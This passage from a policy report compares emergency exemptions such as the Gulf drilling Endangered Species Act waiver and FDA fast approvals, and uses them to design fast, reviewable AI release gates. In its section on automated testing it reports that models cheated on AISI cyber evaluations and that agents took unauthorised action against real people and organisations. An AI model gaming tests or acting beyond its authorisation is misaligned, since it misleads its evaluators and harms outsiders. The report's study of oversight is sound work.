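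In *An Endangered Species Act Exemption Reveals Distrust of Process, Congress, and Courts* (Yale Journal on Regulation), Andrew Mergen and Kranz compare the Gulf exemption with one that President George W. Bush gave the Navy. A court had blocked Navy training exercises under several laws, and Bush exempted the exercises from one of them, which protects coasts. His exemption addressed an existing obstacle to military activity, while the Gulf exemption protected private drilling from a possible future ruling. The government may be right that legal uncertainty is harmful in wartime. But the finding described a risk, and the procedure did not require anyone to ask how likely it was or whether a narrower measure would deal with it, such as an exemption that began only if a court ordered a halt.

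The exemption also extends far beyond the war, since it has no end date and covers drilling that hasn't been planned yet. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs a congressional caucus on the Act, argued that new drilling would probably take longer than the war. Critics found the same weakness in the emergency sale of missiles that contractors still had to build.

### The lawsuits

In late June 2026, Judge Deborah Boardman dismissed the environmental groups' case against the 2025 biological opinion as moot because, under the exemption, the Endangered Species Act no longer governed the drilling (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*). The Marine Mammal Protection Act, which has no comparable committee, still applies.

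Three suits against the exemption itself are pending in the federal district court in Washington, brought by the Center for Biological Diversity, the Natural Resources Defense Council and a coalition that includes Healthy Gulf. The coalition argues that the committee skipped mandatory steps, that section 7(j) covers a particular agency action and not a whole industry, and that Hegseth's finding was arbitrary. The government, joined by the American Petroleum Institute, has moved to dismiss the coalition's case. Briefing finished on 4 August, and the docket for *Healthy Gulf v. Burgum* showed no ruling by 11 October (Hefter, 2026). Three former defence secretaries, William Cohen, Chuck Hagel and Leon Panetta, are among 14 former officials who have asked to file a brief.

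The plaintiffs may struggle to find a decision that a judge will examine. The committee's members said they had no choice, which leaves little reasoning to review, and courts are reluctant to second-guess a defence secretary on national security. If the government wins on both points, six officials will have voted and a seventh will have made a finding without any of them having to justify the result. Even if the plaintiffs win on procedure, Kranz points out, a court could send the matter back to a committee that would have to reach the same answer.

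### A comparable committee for AI releases

Under the ordinary procedure, applying for an exemption was burdensome, and the application could be denied. Section 7(j) removed both restraints, and officials used it in the committee's first wartime case. Someone drafting an override for AI could borrow most of the ordinary procedure, but would have to make it much faster and give the security route different powers.

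Anyone asking the committee to release a model would have to show that no safer alternative would do, such as limiting access to vetted defenders or using a model that had already passed review. The ban on prior commitments would also work well for AI releases, because a ministry that had built an unreviewed model into its systems could not then cite the cost of removing it as a reason for approval.

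Every exemption should come with conditions, as the Grayrocks exemption did. The committee might require the developer to keep the weights on its own machines, limit access to named users and log what they do with the model. Each exemption should cover one version of one model for one purpose. An exemption for "all models used in cyber defence" would be as broad as the Gulf order. Unlike the Act's exemptions, these should not be permanent, because later training can change what a model can do.

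An AI committee's membership needs more thought. The president appoints all seven members of the Endangered Species Committee, and one of them, the army secretary, reports to the defence secretary, whose finding triggered the 2026 vote. The Tellico refusal shows that such a committee can be independent, but the alleged White House pressure in 1992 is a reason not to depend on that independence. An AI committee could keep the five-vote threshold but deny a vote to the department that wants the model and to anyone who reports to it. Following the example of the state's seat, it could also add a member to represent those who would bear the damage, perhaps someone chosen by hospitals and power companies.

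The rule against private lobbying should apply to both the president's staff and the developer. Secret evidence makes a hearing more difficult but doesn't justify dropping it. The acting chair of the Council of Economic Advisers said he had reviewed classified reports before the Gulf vote, so committee members can evidently handle them. A closed hearing would also need a lawyer with a security clearance to argue against releasing the model. The committee would then need to publish its vote and as much of its reasoning as secrecy allows.

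About six months is far too long for an AI emergency, and a committee that cannot act in time gives officials a good argument for bypassing it. A separate security route is therefore justified. A finding by the defence secretary could move a request ahead of others and close the hearing to the public, but the members could still refuse the request. The finding would have to identify the model and its use, and show that the gate was delaying something urgent. Hegseth's request would have failed under that rule because he admitted that the Gulf faced no halt.

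The law should also make the finding reviewable in court and delay the exemption by a day or two so that someone can ask for review. In the Gulf case, the judge would not act before the vote, and the exemption took effect immediately after it. Judges could still reinstate the whale protections, but a ruling after a model's weights were public would come too late. An AI law should therefore leave out Tellico's automatic exemption after a missed deadline.

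A legislature could still pass a rider authorizing the model's release by name, like the one Congress passed for the Tellico Dam. Its members would have to vote for it in public, with the committee's reasons for refusing available to them.

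## Building fast review before the crisis

Speeding up a slow check, such as the Endangered Species Act's ordinary procedure, can keep officials from bypassing it. The argument is that officials grant most waivers because review is slow, so a gate whose review can be finished in days removes that reason to waive it.

Faster review would probably not have prevented some of the waivers described so far. Pompeo's 2019 emergency declaration got arms sales past members of Congress who had already objected, and in 2026 Rubio skipped a review of at most 30 days for missiles that contractors had yet to build. But faster review would have made these waivers harder to justify, because an official who can get an answer within days has to explain why he can't wait that long.

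### What a day of delay costs

A simple inequality shows how much speed matters. Waiving a review looks worthwhile when

D × c > p × d × H

Here D is the review's length in days, c is the harm from each day's delay, p is the chance the model has a serious defect, d is the chance the review finds it, and H is the harm avoided by finding it. The left side is the total harm from waiting, and the right side is the harm the review prevents on average.

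Suppose a ministry wants a new model during a cyberattack. The numbers here are invented. Delay costs $20 million a day, the model has a 5 per cent chance of a serious defect, and finding the defect would avoid $8 billion of harm.

| | 30-day review | 3-day review |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay | $600 million | $60 million |
| Chance of finding a serious defect | 80% | 50% |
| Expected harm avoided | $320 million | $200 million |
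| Does waiving look worthwhile? | Yes | No |

The short review misses more defects than the long one, which adds $120 million of expected harm, but it saves $540 million in delay. An honest official would waive the long review and keep the short one, which is worth running as long as it finds more than 15 per cent of serious defects.

In a quiet month the long review is better. If delay costs only $2 million a day, a 30-day review costs $60 million and avoids $320 million of harm, while a three-day review costs $6 million and avoids $200 million. Their net benefits are equal when delay costs about $4.4 million a day. Developers will want the fast procedure all year, but they shouldn't get it when delay costs less than that.

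It is also harder to justify waiving a short review by exaggerating the cost of delay. Suppose the true cost is $8 million a day, so that even the 30-day review is worth having. A ministry can make waiving that review look sensible by claiming the cost is $20 million a day. To make waiving the 3-day review look sensible, it would have to claim about $67 million, more than eight times the true figure, and outsiders would be much more likely to notice.

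In practice, the harm from delay builds up less evenly than this. An attack may do most of its damage on the first day, in which case a 3-day review is nearly as useless as a 30-day one. H is larger for published weights than for a hosted model. The inequality also leaves out false alarms, in which reviewers hold up a safe model.

The value of d is mostly guesswork. One of the few clues is an old Financial Times report, from April 2025, that OpenAI had been giving some testers days instead of the months it once gave them. A GPT-4 tester told the paper that some dangerous capabilities had emerged only two months into testing. A 3-day review with no prior work would almost certainly have missed them.

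### Work to finish before the model arrives

Much of a review doesn't depend on the new model, so reviewers can do it beforehand. The most useful preparation is probably a baseline of results from running the same tests on the developer's earlier models. If a team tested the previous version in March, it can spend a three-day review in June on what has changed. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) already compares its results for new open-weight models with similar internal tests from 2025. A baseline helps less when a model can do something no earlier model could, because there may be no test for it yet.

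Reviewers also need a standing agreement that gives them access to the model. Without one, lawyers could spend the first days of a crisis negotiating over confidentiality. According to Burges Salmon, a British law firm, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used its standing access at OpenAI to find two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that could, in certain conditions, let an attacker control a user's session remotely. CAISI's trial attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. AISI, which had access to non-public versions of the models and to the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, found more than a dozen further weaknesses. The one-day repair shows how quickly a developer can respond to testers it already works with, but not how long the testers took to find the vulnerabilities.

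Clearances take longer to arrange than access. Classified knowledge about weapons and hacking would make government tests better than private ones, but CAISI's remit covers only unclassified evaluations. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, writes that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements between agencies don't yet exist in usable form. The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists would use as assessors already have secure buildings and technical staff. The Federation suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. It concedes that an extra assessor adds time, which would be a serious drawback in an emergency unless the centres had already tested the developer's earlier models.

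Khan points out that the computing power for evaluations is comparatively cheap because evaluators run models rather than train them, so the main constraints are expert staff and classified computing facilities. A reviewer should still reserve machines in advance, because a crisis that raises demand for the model may also leave no spare capacity for testing it.

Reviewers and developers can agree before a crisis on the tests and on what follows from each result. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) recommend that Chinese regulators require this of developers, and compare the approach to fire-resistant building codes as opposed to fire escapes. Each company would announce which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what level counts as a threshold, and which safeguards it will add when a model crosses one. If a release gate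 works this way, nobody has to argue during an emergency about what a bad score means.

Building the tests takes a lot of engineering time at the start. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, expects evaluation suites can then run for many years without major updates. That seems optimistic for hacking tests, since AISI reports that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months.

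Extra staff for a surge could be borrowed from other agencies or paid for through a Commerce Department fund for one-off needs. IFP lists both options but calls such loans piecemeal, and borrowed staff are of little use if they have never run the tests. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed regular emergency drills, a standing preparedness unit, inspectors stationed inside AI companies, and written plans with set triggers. A drill could also supply the missing number in the inequality if someone planted defects in an old model, gave the team three days, and counted how many it found.

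### Rasser's 30 days and 72 hours

Rasser's July 2026 proposal sets a timetable for much of this. The statutory agency he proposes would normally take 30 days to review a model before release, with third-party validation and written findings. He expects this to add "process more than calendar time", because the review would run largely in parallel with the weeks developers already spend attacking their own models to find weaknesses. Thirty days is becoming a customary figure. Executive Order 14409 uses it as a maximum, as does the plan that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July. Under that plan, as quoted in Import AI (2026), developers would at first share models voluntarily.

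Rasser adds a 72-hour emergency review for credible and acute threats. The agency could then issue a temporary order, have the finding independently validated, and publish or file a written determination within 30 days. He wants the remedy to fit the problem. A narrow jailbreak might need only a patch and monitoring, while a dangerous capability behind weak safeguards would justify temporary limits on access.

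Rasser's emergency review is designed to restrict a model, though, and would not release one sooner. It starts with a specific claim that somebody has found a flaw. Rasser answers the objection that developers probe their own products for months by saying that the agency would only be checking the claimed flaw against baselines it already had.

When a ministry wants a model released in three days, reviewers must search for unknown flaws, which is harder than confirming a reported one. They could reasonably attempt this for a narrow release to named users while the full review continued, but a three-day review would be a poor basis for letting a developer publish the weights.

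### How long reviews take now

The institutes seldom publish start and finish dates for confidential pre-release tests. The recent tests with the clearest dates were of Chinese models that were already public or about to be. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July, and published it nine days after that. The 21-page report covers general ability, hacking, biological questions, and resistance to jailbreaks and to attacks that take over an AI agent.

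A narrower review went faster. Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 online on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking. Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’*, reports that the two institutes published it on 23 July, that the model's safeguards had failed in testing, and that the weights came out anyway. Neither institute had any power over a Chinese company's release, but with very little notice two governments had produced a usable finding before the irreversible step of publishing the weights.

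In August, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. At least one company in a fast race was evidently able to accept a two-week delay.

Based on these few cases, it looks feasible to review one type of risk in a week and to complete a broad assessment in three weeks. None of the reviews took place in a declared emergency, and giving an answer in three days would require better preparation than any of them showed.

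### What automated testing has changed

Software can now do much of an evaluator's routine work. AISI has released optstop, which keeps a test running where the result is still uncertain and stops it where the estimate is precise or stable enough. Another tool, Transect, helps staff follow what an AI agent did and decide which parts to read closely. Without it, an evaluator may have to read hundreds of pages of reasoning to learn whether the model solved a problem or the test was faulty.

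Other AISI findings are reasons to be wary of a quick score. Standard tests cap the computing power an agent may use, and raising the cap changes how capable the agent appears. A hurried reviewer who set a low cap could pass a model that becomes much more dangerous when a patient attacker gives it more computing power. AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a person still has to check how a model got its result.

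Testing has become hazardous too. During a routine cyber evaluation at AISI, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI has since changed its security arrangements and says it has more to do. Reviewers in a crisis would be tempted to cut back on containment, so it has to be in place before the model arrives.

### The people who would do it

The American centre is small. Rasser counts roughly 30 staff, about $30 million in total funding since 2024 and more than 40 evaluations. IFP put the centre's operating budget in May 2026 at $15 million, and estimated that it would need $26 million a year for basic evaluations and $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, partly for rapid testing of frontier systems. By the invented figures above, replacing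 one 30-day review with a 3-day one in a crisis would save a net $420 million, enough to fund the centre at $84 million a year for five years.

Rasser puts American funding at about a tenth of what the British institute, AISI, spends. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government budget. In May 2024, AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, about as many people as the American centre employs in total. AISI's first trends report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests covering more than 30 models.

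Congress may write the American centre into law and authorise its funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill to do this, which the House Science committee approved in June. The centre now has a new name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes its agreements with developers as voluntary.

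The US centre for AI testing has also moved closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, says the administration planned in October to transfer three of the centre's senior officials there. A month later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The claim about publishing may be too strong, because NIST is taking comments on one of the centre's draft guides until February 2027. More money and staff would not make a crisis review trustworthy if the evaluators answered to the people asking for the release.

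### When the reviewer is late

Even a well-prepared reviewer will sometimes miss a deadline, and the timeout rule then determines whether the model can be released. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published on 2 June, would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. The law would set a time limit, and if CAISI missed it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could deploy the model "without penalty".

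OpenAI gains from such a rule, but there is a fair case for it. Otherwise, an agency that Congress had severely underfunded could halt an industry without finding anything wrong. OpenAI also says the requirement should begin only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, and asks for permanent legal status, faster hiring and classified computing for the centre.

Khan objects that the rule makes the check weakest when the reviewers are busiest. She would fund the evaluator to match its workload, or replace automatic permission with a time-limited extension. The problem gets worse in an emergency, because several developers may submit models in the same week and other agencies may want their experts back. An executive that wanted a model released could reassign a dozen evaluators and wait for automatic permission, without needing a waiver.

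The evaluator proposed in OpenAI's blueprint could not block a release even if it finished on time. It would recommend safeguards, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. Under this report's definition, that is a compulsory review but not a gate, so a missed deadline would deprive the public of information without removing any power to refuse release. The blueprint is stricter about government use, where federal agencies could not run frontier systems on government-owned machines unless the systems had undergone a recognised safety evaluation. An agency that wanted to use a model whose review was overdue would still have to wait, unless someone waived that rule too.

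Shorter deadlines make the timeout rule more important, because a broken test or a sick colleague that a team could absorb in a 30-day review will often make a three-day review late. If developers could release a model whenever its review ran late, many three-day reviews would end in permission by default. A late emergency review should instead get a single short extension, with the reason recorded. The clock should also stop while reviewers wait for an answer from the developer, or a company could use up the review time by replying slowly.

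After the extension, the law could allow the developer to give named users logged access to the model on the developer's own machines, but forbid it to publish the weights until the review is complete. Orders that restrict a model need the opposite default, and under Rasser's plan they lapse if the government is late.

### The vaccine Europe reviewed in advance

A flu vaccine has to match the virus, and nobody knows which virus will cause the next pandemic. To prepare in advance, the European Medicines Agency began accepting "mock-up" dossiers in the 2000s. A manufacturer made a vaccine against a strain that few people had been exposed to, such as H5N1 bird flu, and the agency examined the factory, the production method, the trial results and the adjuvant (an ingredient that strengthens the immune response). When a pandemic came, the company would substitute the new strain, and the regulators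 would concentrate on what had changed.

GlaxoSmithKline's Pandemrix received its mock-up approval in May 2008. The World Health Organization declared the H1N1 swine flu pandemic on 11 June 2009, and the European Commission authorised the H1N1 version on 29 September, 110 days later. Much of that time went into making and testing the vaccine, work that reviewers could not have sped up.

The agency also used rolling review, in which assessors read each batch of data as it arrives, before the application is complete. It did so again for COVID-19. Assessors began reading data on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in early October 2020, the companies applied formally at the end of November, and the agency recommended approval on 21 December. A standard assessment can take up to 210 days, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions.

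Both methods carry over to AI fairly well. Evaluators could test versions of a model during training and leave only the last checks for the end, as long as those checks cover the exact version the developer plans to release. A late round of training can change how a model behaves, much as a new strain changes a vaccine.

About 30 million Europeans received the vaccine Pandemrix. In August 2010, doctors in Sweden and Finland reported an unusual number of children and teenagers with narcolepsy, a lifelong disorder that causes sudden attacks of sleep. A 2012 study of Finnish cases by Nohynek and colleagues found a yearly rate of 9 per 100,000 among vaccinated people aged 4 to 19, compared with 0.7 among the unvaccinated. This was roughly one extra case for every 16,000 young people vaccinated. In July 2011, the European Medicines Agency advised against using Pandemrix in people under 20 in most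 circumstances.

Haste was probably not the main reason the reviewers missed it. A trial with 5,000 children would have had only about a 27 per cent chance of producing even one extra case, and a single case would have looked like coincidence. Another six months with the same dossier would not have helped, since d in the inequality was close to zero at any speed of review.

The mock-up may have contributed in another way. A leading hypothesis is that part of the H1N1 virus resembles a molecule that helps keep people awake, so the immune system attacked the wrong target. Scientists have not settled this, and a similar Canadian vaccine with the same adjuvant showed a much smaller risk, if any. But if the hypothesis is right, testing the H5N1 version could not have revealed the problem. An AI reviewer who relies on an earlier model's baseline could likewise miss problems caused by whatever is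 new in the next model.

Doctors noticed the first cases, and researchers then used Finland's national health registers, which existed before the pandemic, to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated children across the country. A developer that hosts its own model can keep comparable logs and search them for rare failures, but nobody keeps such records for copies of published weights that other people run on their own machines.

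## What faster drug approval kept and what it lost

European regulators prepared for a flu pandemic by reviewing mock-up vaccines in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has relied more on shortcuts for individual products, which it has used for over thirty years, in ordinary times as well as in crises. Researchers have since followed hundreds of the drugs approved this way, which provides unusually good evidence of what happens when regulators speed up a gate.

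### Five shortcuts

Since 1962, a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has had to supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials that the drug works, as well as evidence that it is safe. Five routes speed up approval by changing different parts of the process.

| Route | What it changes | Proof needed before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Priority review | The FDA aims to decide in 6 months instead of 10 | Unchanged |
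| Fast track | The company meets the FDA more often and can submit its application in parts | Unchanged |
| Breakthrough therapy | Senior FDA staff advise the company intensively from an early stage | Unchanged |
| Accelerated approval | The FDA accepts a substitute measure of benefit | An effect "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, with further trials to follow |
| Emergency use authorisation | The standard of proof falls | Reason to believe that the product "may be effective" |

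A surrogate endpoint is a substitute measure that doctors can observe sooner than the result patients care about. In cancer trials it is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink. Researchers can count that within months, but they may need years to learn whether those patients live longer.

One drug can take several of these routes. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* covers 32 accelerated approvals from 2009 to 2018, of which 28 also had priority review and 17 had breakthrough status. When a drug that took several routes performs worse than expected, it is hard to know which route was responsible.

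### How an emergency authorisation works

Congress created emergency use authorisation in 2004, and the FDA first used it the following year, for an anthrax vaccine that the military wanted to give its troops. First, the secretary of defence, homeland security or health, depending on the threat, determines that an emergency exists or could well arise. The health secretary then declares that the circumstances justify emergency authorisations for a class of products. For COVID-19, Health Secretary Alex Azar made the determination on 4 February 2020 and the declaration for drugs and vaccines on 27 March.

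Neither step releases a product. The FDA must still examine each one and find that:

- the disease is serious or life-threatening;
- it is reasonable to believe, on all the available evidence, that the product may be effective;
- the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks;
- no adequate, approved and available alternative exists.

A defence secretary therefore has much less power here than under the national security clause of the Endangered Species Act, where his finding settles the outcome. He can open the emergency route, but a health agency decides which products can use it. The weak point is the agency's finding that a product "may be effective". The law requires controlled trials only "if available", so a product with almost no good evidence can still qualify.

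The FDA attaches conditions to each authorisation. Patients and doctors must normally receive a fact sheet on the risks, patients must be told that they can refuse, and harmful reactions must be reported. The agency can also restrict who receives the product, and it can revise or revoke an authorisation when the product no longer meets the test or public safety requires it. All authorisations under a declaration lapse when the health secretary ends the declaration, but the law sets no date for ending it. The law also leaves these decisions to the agency's discretion, so courts will rarely review them.

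### Hydroxychloroquine and plasma

On 28 March 2020, the day after Azar's declaration, the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine and a related malaria drug, chloroquine, for hospital patients who could not join a trial. President Trump had been promoting hydroxychloroquine for more than a week. The evidence consisted of laboratory results and small, mostly uncontrolled reports on patients.

The request came from a government office that develops medical countermeasures. Its director, Rick Bright, later wrote in a whistleblower complaint that political appointees wanted much wider access, and that he accepted a hospital-only authorisation as a compromise. If so, the conditions did some good, but they couldn't control the wider use of hydroxychloroquine, because the FDA had approved it for other diseases decades earlier and any doctor could prescribe it. Some lupus patients who depended on the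 drug struggled to get it.

In June, researchers running RECOVERY, a large randomised trial in British hospitals, announced that hydroxychloroquine did not help. In their published results, 27.0 per cent of the 1,561 patients who received it died within 28 days, compared with 25.0 per cent of the 3,155 who received usual care. That difference could easily be due to chance. The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, after 79 days. It could act fairly quickly largely because Britain had run the trial.

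Convalescent plasma, the antibody-rich part of blood from recovered patients, followed in August. More than 70,000 Americans had already received it through a programme led by the Mayo Clinic, which had no untreated group for comparison. Senior scientists at the National Institutes of Health reportedly urged the FDA to wait for better data. On 22 August, Trump accused the "deep state" at the FDA of slowing treatments and vaccines. The agency authorised plasma the next day, the day before the Republican convention.

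At the announcement, FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn said that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 COVID-19 patients. He had mistaken a relative reduction in deaths for an absolute one. About 9 per cent of patients given antibody-rich plasma died within a week, against about 14 per cent of those given plasma with few antibodies, a difference of 5 in 100. Hahn apologised a day later. When the RECOVERY trial tested plasma on 11,558 hospital patients, 24 per cent died both among those who received it and among those who didn't.

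The FDA narrowed its plasma authorisation in February 2021 to plasma with high antibody levels, and again that December to patients with weak immune systems, but never had to abandon plasma entirely. A later American trial found that outpatients who received it early were about half as likely to need hospital care. But in August 2020 no one could have known from the evidence which patients would benefit, and the authorisation gave patients a reason not to join the trials that could show this.

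### The two-month rule for vaccines

That autumn the same agency defended a much stricter check. The emergency statute allowed it to authorise a vaccine if it found that the product "may be effective". FDA officials instead wanted a large randomised trial with a median follow-up of at least two months after the final dose, meaning that at least half the participants had been watched for that long. Serious reactions to vaccines usually appear within about six weeks. The requirement also made authorisation before the presidential election on 3 November almost impossible.

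The FDA needed White House clearance to publish the rule as formal guidance, and clearance stalled. On 23 September, Trump said that the guidance sounded like "a political move" and that he might not approve it. On 6 October, FDA officials published the same criteria in briefing papers for a meeting of the agency's outside vaccine advisers. The White House cleared the guidance later that day, and Trump called it a "political hit job".

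The standard was hard to drop for several reasons. Peter Marks, the career scientist who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, had said in August that he would resign if the government pushed through a vaccine before anyone had shown it to be safe and effective. In September, nine drug companies publicly pledged to wait for large trials before applying. The FDA had also told the companies what it expected, so they were planning around the two months whether or not the guidance appeared. The advisers would meet in public, where any of them could ask why the follow-up was too short.

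Pfizer and BioNTech announced their first efficacy results on 9 November 2020 and applied for emergency authorisation on the 20th, once they had the follow-up data. The FDA's advisers voted 17 to 4 for authorisation on 10 December, with one abstention. The next day, the Washington Post reported that the White House chief of staff had told FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn to authorise the vaccine by nightfall or resign, an account Hahn disputed. The FDA authorised the vaccine that evening, but by then the pressure could speed up the decision only by hours.

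The check held, since the reviewers finished it before release and could have refused. The law did little to protect it, because it gives the authorising power to the health secretary, who delegates it to the FDA. Azar, the secretary at the time, could probably have made the decision himself. But he and Trump could not easily have found a company willing to apply early, or hidden the missing data from the advisers. An AI reviewer could get similar protection by publishing the required tests before a crisis, in a document that no political office has to clear.

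The harm from waiting seems to have been modest. The wait between the efficacy results and the application was eleven days, or perhaps a few weeks counting an earlier look at the data that Pfizer dropped after talking with the FDA. More than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of Covid by early December, so even eleven days mattered. But factories kept making doses during the wait, and fewer than three million Americans had received a first dose by the end of the year.

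### Approvals just before a deadline

In 1992, Congress required drug companies to pay the FDA fees in exchange for decisions on most applications within a set time. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* put the fees at about half of the $680 million that the FDA expected to spend on new drug reviews in 2008. If the FDA misses a deadline, it risks losing some of this money, but the drug is not automatically approved. OpenAI and De Mooy, by contrast, want permission to be automatic when an AI review is overdue.

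Reviewers still hurry to meet deadlines. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, analysed when decisions were made on 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before the deadlines existed, approvals did not cluster in the sixth month.

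Whether these approvals are worse is disputed. In a March 2008 article with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, first reported that they were. Of the drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, 14 per cent were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, compared with 3 per cent of drugs approved at other times. FDA staff found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter acknowledged omitting four or five warnings, though he said the agency's own records also had gaps. His corrected figures, as KFF Health News reported, were 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 per cent of 226 others. That is only about 13 drugs against 11, so reclassifying a few could change the ratio considerably.

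In the 2012 study, Carpenter and his co-authors repeated the comparison for 337 drugs, controlling for the disease treated, the drug's novelty and priority status, and the company's experience. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. They suspect that deadlines do the most harm in the final stage of review, when reviewers settle the label and the plan for managing known risks.

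Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disagree in *Time Enough for Safety*. They used what they describe as a clean data set, added variables they think Carpenter's team should have included, and found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in this result, but that doesn't make the criticism wrong.

A third group, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), found a similar link with different measures in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*. They followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. HealthDay (2017) reports 123 safety events: 3 withdrawals, 61 black-box warnings and 59 safety communications. These affected 32 per cent of the products. Events were 1.9 times as frequent after approvals near a deadline and 2.2 times as frequent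 after accelerated approval. Many of these products also appear in Carpenter's data, so this support is only partly independent.

In the same study, however, products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest. Reviewers probably finish quickly when the evidence is clear, so this doesn't prove that fast reviews are safe. But it suggests that a short review is less dangerous than one that reviewers haven't finished by the deadline.

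None of these studies can show that a particular drug should have stayed off the market, because a drug with a new warning may still do far more good than harm. They also cannot rule out that harder cases take until the deadline. The number of events also depends on how hard the FDA looks for them. Downing told Pharmacy Times that the large number of findings showed that the agency takes its responsibilities seriously, although the risks emerged about four years after approval on average. Most of the main trials before approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. As with Pandemrix, more time reviewing such data would not reveal a rare or slow-developing harm.

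### Cancer drugs and the trials that came late

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 in response to the AIDS epidemic. Patients had been dying while experimental drugs went through trials, and in October 1988 activists blockaded the agency's headquarters. Under accelerated approval, a company can get a drug approved early based on a substitute measure of benefit, but must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients really benefit. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

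Most accelerated approvals now go to cancer drugs. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) used public FDA data to follow 46 of them from 2013 to 2017, counting each use of a drug separately. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of the 46, or 43 per cent. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, so at least 9 were converted without evidence of either benefit. Companies or the agency had withdrawn another 10, and 7 were still unresolved.

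Not all of the 26 approvals without a demonstrated benefit are failures. Seven still had trials running, and a larger or longer trial might yet find an effect. In many of the others, the drug delayed the growth of the cancer, which some patients value. But the FDA relied on longer survival for only 19 of the 48 conversions to regular approval between 2013 and 2023, and it made one conversion after a confirmatory trial with a negative result.

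The strongest defence of accelerated approval is that patients also die when good drugs are delayed. Officials who approve a harmful drug can expect angry hearings in Congress, while the people who die waiting for a good one are much harder to identify. This biases drug reviewers towards caution, the opposite of the bias of a defence minister who wants an AI model released. The usual example of a drug worth approving quickly is imatinib, which treats a form of leukaemia. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2001 after a review of less than three months, and the drug turned a disease that killed most patients within years into one that most can live with.

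*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, received cancer drugs between accelerated approval and a final decision, and how much longer they lived as a result. About 179,000 people got early access to drugs for 90 uses, and together they gained about 76,000 years of life, or roughly five months each. The estimate leaves out younger patients and depends on fitting simple curves to trial results, but the gain is too large to dismiss.

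It is also very uneven, with three of the 90 approvals accounting for 68 per cent of the years gained. More than half of the patients received drugs for uses with no demonstrated survival benefit, and 17 per cent received them for uses that companies or the FDA later withdrew. Nobody could be sure in advance which few drugs would bring large gains, which is an argument for releasing drugs early and then finding out quickly which of them work.

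The system has failed on the second half of that bargain. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* traces 38 drugs with accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2017. The FDA required 52 confirmatory trials and typically allowed about four years for them. At the end of 2020, 16 drugs had not gained regular approval. The trials for nine of these were unfinished, and those for three more had ended without published results. Some of the deadlines had not yet passed, but a company has little reason to hurry when it can sell the drug in the meantime and the trial results might lead to the drug's withdrawal.

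A long wait for full approval can be a warning sign. According to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, drugs whose confirmatory trials showed longer survival gained full approval after a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for the others.

Withdrawing a drug could take even longer. The FDA gave accelerated approval in 2011 to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. A confirmatory trial with about 1,700 women failed in 2019. The agency proposed withdrawal in 2020, held a hearing in 2022 and removed the drug in April 2023, four years after the failed trial.

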